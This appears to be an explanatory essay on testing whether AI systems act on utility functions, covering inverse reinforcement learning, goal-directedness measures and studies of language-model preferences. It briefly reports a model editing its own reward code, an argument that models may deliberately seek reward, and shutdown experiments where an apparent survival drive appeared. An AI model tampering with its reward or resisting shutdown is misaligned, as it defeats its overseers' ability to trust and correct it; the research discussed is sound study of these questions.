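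Even an agent that keeps its goals may be unable to justify improving its own reasoning. Suppose an agent wants to replace itself with a faster version that uses the same proof system. It first wants to prove that any action the new version proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, so it has no general reason to trust the new version's other proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and it proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must drop at least one assumption behind Löb's theorem, such as that an agent which knows something also knows that it knows it.

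## Testing whether an AI system acts on a utility function

We can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function if we choose the function to fit, as we did for GoWestAgent. Grace (2021), summarising an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, notes that this works even for a creature that just twitches on the ground.

A test is useful only if an agent can fail it. One way to ensure this is to restrict the utility function to a few outcomes, such as ten, and have the agent choose between each pair once. The agent can make these 45 choices in 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways. Only 10! = 3,628,800 of these match a ranking of the ten outcomes, so an agent that flipped coins would match one about once in ten million attempts.

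Another test is to estimate the agent's utilities from some of its choices and use them to predict the rest. GoWestAgent's utility function predicts its choices in new games only because we wrote the agent's rule into it, so the function adds no information beyond the rule.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest case, a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

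Even a sensible reward function is hard to infer from behavior. Suppose we know that Pac-Man values a pellet at 10 points and a move at −1, but not how many points D he would lose by dying. At the junction, a ghost comes left with probability p, so going left is worth 9 − pD and going right is worth −1. If he goes right when p is 0.1, D must be at least 100, but it could be a million. Watching him at junctions with different values of p narrows the range. If he goes left when p is 1.9% and right when it is 2.1%, D is between about 476 and 526.

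This calculation assumes that Pac-Man knows the true probabilities. A Pac-Man who would lose only 250 points, but who thinks ghosts are twice as likely to come as they really are, makes the same choices at these junctions. Levine notes that many combinations of a goal and a model of the world fit the same behaviour, so we can't infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the problem more general by allowing any kind of irrationality. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Three such pairs fit GoWestAgent:

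| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Go west if possible and otherwise stop, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move GoWestAgent would make, 0 for others | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each move GoWestAgent would make, 0 for others | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

More observation doesn't help, because all three pairs predict exactly the same moves. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. These pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be, since each needs little more than a description of the policy itself. A realistic account of a person, with separate descriptions of what they want and how they go wrong, would probably be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account adds only two minus signs, so the view that people want the opposite of what they pursue and fail at everything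 is barely more complex than the view that they want what they pursue.

Simplicity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, though they expect it to hold in any reasonable one. They conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

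Which pair of beliefs and utility function is correct may not matter for predicting moves in familiar circumstances, but it matters when circumstances change. In the trapped maze, for example, minimax Pac-Man's pessimism about the ghosts led to the same moves as a wish to die would have. If we tell him that the ghosts move at random, he will turn west if he wants points but still charge at the ghosts if he wants to die. This test relies on an assumption about how Pac-Man works, namely that the information changes his beliefs but not his goal.

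### Measuring goal-directedness

We can also test whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it adapts. Levine's example is a thermostat with its output rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. For Pac-Man, we could block a corridor so that the only way west starts with a step east. GoWestAgent would stop at the wall, while a search program with the goal of reaching the western edge would take the detour.

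*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it maximises a given utility function, with some random mistakes, than by guessing. Suppose we predict that Pac-Man will take the pellet at a two-way junction with probability 0.9, and he does so nine times out of ten. The average gain over guessing is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per choice, where 1 bit would mean perfect prediction. If he moves at random, the gain is zero. The score depends on which utility functions we allow. If they can depend on whole histories, every agent that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, so GoWestAgent scores as high as a planner.

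Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that if an agent with a known utility function does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes in its circumstances, we can reconstruct a model of cause and effect from its choices. Suppose a door separates the ghost from the junction, and we open it with probability α. Pac-Man thinks that the ghost will reach the left square with probability q if the door is open and can't reach it if the door is closed. Dying subtracts 500 points, so he goes left as long as 500αq is less than 10. If he switches to going right when α passes 0.2, then q must be 0.1.

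The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, so it doesn't apply to most of what happens in a real game. It also requires us to know the utility function already. Although the agent's choices imply a model, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent stores one.

A cruder measure, the "time horizon", doesn't consider goals. It is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. For software tasks, it had risen from seconds to about sixteen hours by May 2026. A long time horizon is evidence that a system can stay on task, but it doesn't show whether the system has any goal beyond the task it was given.

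### Training on a reward and pursuing it

We usually know what reward a system was trained on, but that reward may not be the system's goal. Turner argues that reward supplies the adjustments that training makes to a network but need not become the network's goal, an argument Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote.

The argument is clearest for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose a network goes left at a junction half the time. On one run it goes left, eats a pellet and earns 9 points. In the simplest method, the training program multiplies the 9 by a learning rate, say 0.1, and by the probability of the other move, 0.5. It adds the result, 0.45, to the logarithm of the odds of going left, which raises the probability from 50% to 61%. The network never receives the number 9, and it would play the same way if we deleted the score after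 training.

If the pellets in the training mazes are always to the west, these updates could produce a network that pursues pellets or one that heads west. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2022 with CoinRun, a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

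One reply is that some agents are built to pursue reward. AIXI does so by definition, and a Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest *predicted* return, even if its predictions are wrong in a new maze. Turner and Tadepalli therefore make the point "especially" about policy-gradient methods.

Another reply concerns more capable systems. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a model which understood its own training could score highest by deliberately working out what earns reward, so training would favour such models over those whose goals only overlap with the reward. Turner's view suggests the counter-argument that updates can strengthen only tendencies a network already shows, so training could reinforce acting for the sake of reward only in a network that had already started to do so.

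There is some evidence that training can lead a model to seek reward. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In 45 of 32,768 trials on a new task, the model edited the code that calculated its own reward. A learned habit of exploiting loopholes could explain these rare edits just as well as a desire for reward. For now, nobody can reliably predict a system's goals from its training, and Levine considers the lack of a theory for doing so an important gap.

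### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

If we can't infer a language model's goals from its training, we can try to estimate them from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders because many models favour one position. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent.

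Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that make the observed answers most likely.

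*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every σ is 1. A gap of 1 between two means then gives a 76% chance of choosing the outcome with the higher mean, and a gap of 2 gives 92%. So if a model chooses A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time, it should choose A over C 92% of the time. If it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, no set of means fits all three results. The method doesn't need every pair. Its 500 items form 124,750 pairs, and it tests 12,500 of them.

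The scale of these utilities comes from how reliably the model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from gambles. A Pac-Man who always takes 11 points over 10 would seem to value 11 far more, although he wouldn't risk much for the extra point. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models.

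The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models and outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

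Some of the fitted preferences are troubling. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied a preference for one Japanese life over as many as about ten American lives, though the model's answer to a direct question might contradict this. They also found that a simple formula could estimate larger models' utilities from their internal activity almost as accurately as the fit to their choices. This is evidence that the networks contain the information, but they may not use it to make decisions.

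### How well the choices hold together

A utility function rules out cycles like the professor's preferences among three contracts. If a coin flip decides the choice between each pair of three outcomes, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so random choice produces a cycle 25% of the time. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend when 20 models chose which of two questions from the website Quora to answer. The correlation between a model's capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, and chance could easily explain it. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because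 a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Those results are appropriate for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but a tendency to choose whatever comes first makes it harder to tell whether more capable models have clearer preferences about the work.

Avoiding cycles among unrelated outcomes is a fairly easy test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder one, which strengthens one feature of an outcome at a time. If Pac-Man prefers a cherry to an apple, and two cherries to one, he should also prefer two cherries to the apple. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had each model choose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. This produced 3,000 curves of seven points per model, and a curve passed if the model never chose a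 better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Curves in order, without reasoning | Curves in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

A model that gave a firm but random answer for each version would pass 8 times out of 128, or about 6% of the time, so all these models do much better than chance. They can also put the versions in the right order. When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it preferred the better one 99% of the time, even without reasoning. Its choices failed to follow that order only when it compared the versions with something else.

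The test is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at one step fails the whole curve. Most of the curves did rise overall. But a completely flat curve passes. Ajayi and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect choices that the changes didn't affect. With reasoning, more of GPT-5.4's curves were in order, but the share with a clear upward trend fell from 77.2% to 66.3%. The benefit of reasoning may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell with reasoning.

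The results also complicate the claim that coherence rises with scale. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make its preferences more orderly, but they didn't test this.

An agent's preferences can also be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve much better than the constant discount factor used in reinforcement learning. For example, if money in n months is worth 1/(1 + n) of its value today, an agent would take $1,000 now over $1,500 next month, which is worth only $750 today. But it would plan to wait for $1,500 in thirteen months, worth $107 today, rather than take $1,000 in twelve months, worth $77. A year later, if it still used this curve, it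 would take the $1,000 instead.

### Numbers given on someone else's behalf

Companies also use language models to estimate what people want, such as when choosing a flight for a customer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these estimates are consistent with each other. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences, then asked for judgments in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels.

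Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $350 for flight A and $480 for flight B. A costs $300 and B costs $400, so the person would be $50 better off with A and $80 better off with B. If we then ask the model how much B's price would have to change for the person to have no preference between the flights, its answer should be a $30 increase. If its answer is a $20 decrease, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

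Ford and colleagues looked for the set of values that best fit all of a model's average answers. For flights and apartments, the remaining errors were typically 2% to 6% of the price, but for hotels they were 19% to 45%. All six models failed the overall test of whether one utility function could explain their answers. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite choices.

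Five models failed in all nine groups of questions. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four, but it had the largest errors for hotels, so it isn't necessarily the most consistent. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to tell from noise.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent, which is reasonable for small differences in price. A greater limitation is that Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so we can't tell whether a human assistant would do better. The results are still a good reason to be careful with a model's dollar estimates.

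### From choices to behaviour

A model could rank outcomes consistently without using that ranking in anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models use their rankings by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but the models were only stating what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

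Wang and colleagues had the model do the task it picked, so its choice had consequences. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones that took about as much text, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They nearly always preferred questions designed to elicit the sort of reflective essay they write when they can write anything.

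These preferences affect which work a model chooses. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether they also affect the quality of its work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese into English. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won a competition. For each task, one version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. A panel of three other models judged the two pieces without seeing the promise.

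| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Plain request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The comparison with the request for effort shows that the models weren't already doing their best and that the judges could recognise better work. The harmful outcomes show that a promised result could affect the writing, although the models may have learned in training to hold back when a request looks harmful.

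Larger differences in utility didn't improve the models' work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, since a model that knows it is only writing text for a test has no reason to think a better essay will save anyone. But the same objection applies to Mazeika and colleagues' questions about imaginary outcomes, so it is hard to accept their results as evidence of goals while dismissing this result. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time, and they accept that preferences could affect behaviour in other settings. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects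 on their performance.

### Why the results are compatible

A utility function can predict 94% of a model's choices even when the model gets most of its curves out of order, because the 94% is an average over single choices, while a curve passes only if all six steps between its seven versions are in order. If each step independently has an 86% chance of being in order, the whole curve passes 0.86⁶ = 40% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.4's result without reasoning. A 91.5% chance per step gives 59%, close to its result with reasoning.

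The pairs also differ in difficulty, because two outcomes from a varied list are often far apart in utility, while neighbouring versions of one outcome are close together. In the simple version of Thurstone's model, an agent chooses the outcome with higher utility 98% of the time when the gap is 3, but only 56% when the gap is 0.2. This may be why more capable AI models can have fewer cycles without having more orderly curves.

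The result on work quality concerns a different stage of behaviour. A program could have a fixed ranking of 500 outcomes and use it only when asked to choose between two of them. If a separate part of the program wrote essays without using the ranking, the program would pass every test of cycles and held-out choices, but offering it a preferred outcome would not improve its essays. If it also used the ranking to choose between tasks, it would behave much like the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Language models needn't work this way, but the example shows that a system can choose according to a fixed ranking even if offering it preferred outcomes doesn't improve its work.

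Interpreting Ford and colleagues' results also requires distinguishing a model's own preferences from its estimates of someone else's. A model with perfectly consistent preferences could be bad at guessing what a traveller would pay for a hotel, and a program with no preferences could give consistent prices by looking them up in a table.

### How to judge a claim that a system has a utility function

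Suppose someone claims that an AI system has a utility function. The following steps make the claim precise enough to check.

1. **Specify what the utilities apply to.** They might apply to final scores, described outcomes or tasks. If they can apply to whole histories without restriction, there is nothing to test.
2. **Write down the assumed options and beliefs.** A system may pass up a good outcome because it doesn't know the option exists or expects it to fail. Without these assumptions, the same choices fit many different goals.
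3. **Predict new choices.** Fit the utilities to some of the choices and predict the others. Compare the result with guessing and with simple rules, such as "always pick the first option". A utility function that does no better than a simple rule adds nothing.
4. **Vary the question.** Swap the order of the options, reword them, make one outcome slightly better and ask for the same judgment in another form. If the claim is about expected utility, include gambles, since a ranking of certain outcomes says nothing about risk.
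5. **Look for effects outside the questionnaire.** Let the system act on its choices, and check whether it adapts when the usual route to a preferred outcome is blocked. If nothing happens, include a comparison like the request for effort, to make sure that the test could have detected a change.
6. **Try other explanations.** The system may be following an instruction, repeating a habit from training or responding to signs of a test. In the shutdown experiments, for example, clearer instructions removed what had looked like a drive to survive. If researchers can examine the program or network, they should check whether changing the supposed utilities changes what the system does.

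If a system passes some of these steps and fails others, a narrower claim may still be true. For example, a model may rank policies consistently when asked to choose between two, but we need evidence from the fifth step to claim that it will work to bring about the policies it ranks highest. We can skip most of the procedure for a Pac-Man program that uses expectimax, because we can open the file, find the evaluation function and change the value of a ghost. If Pac-Man then starts chasing different things, the program was acting on that value.
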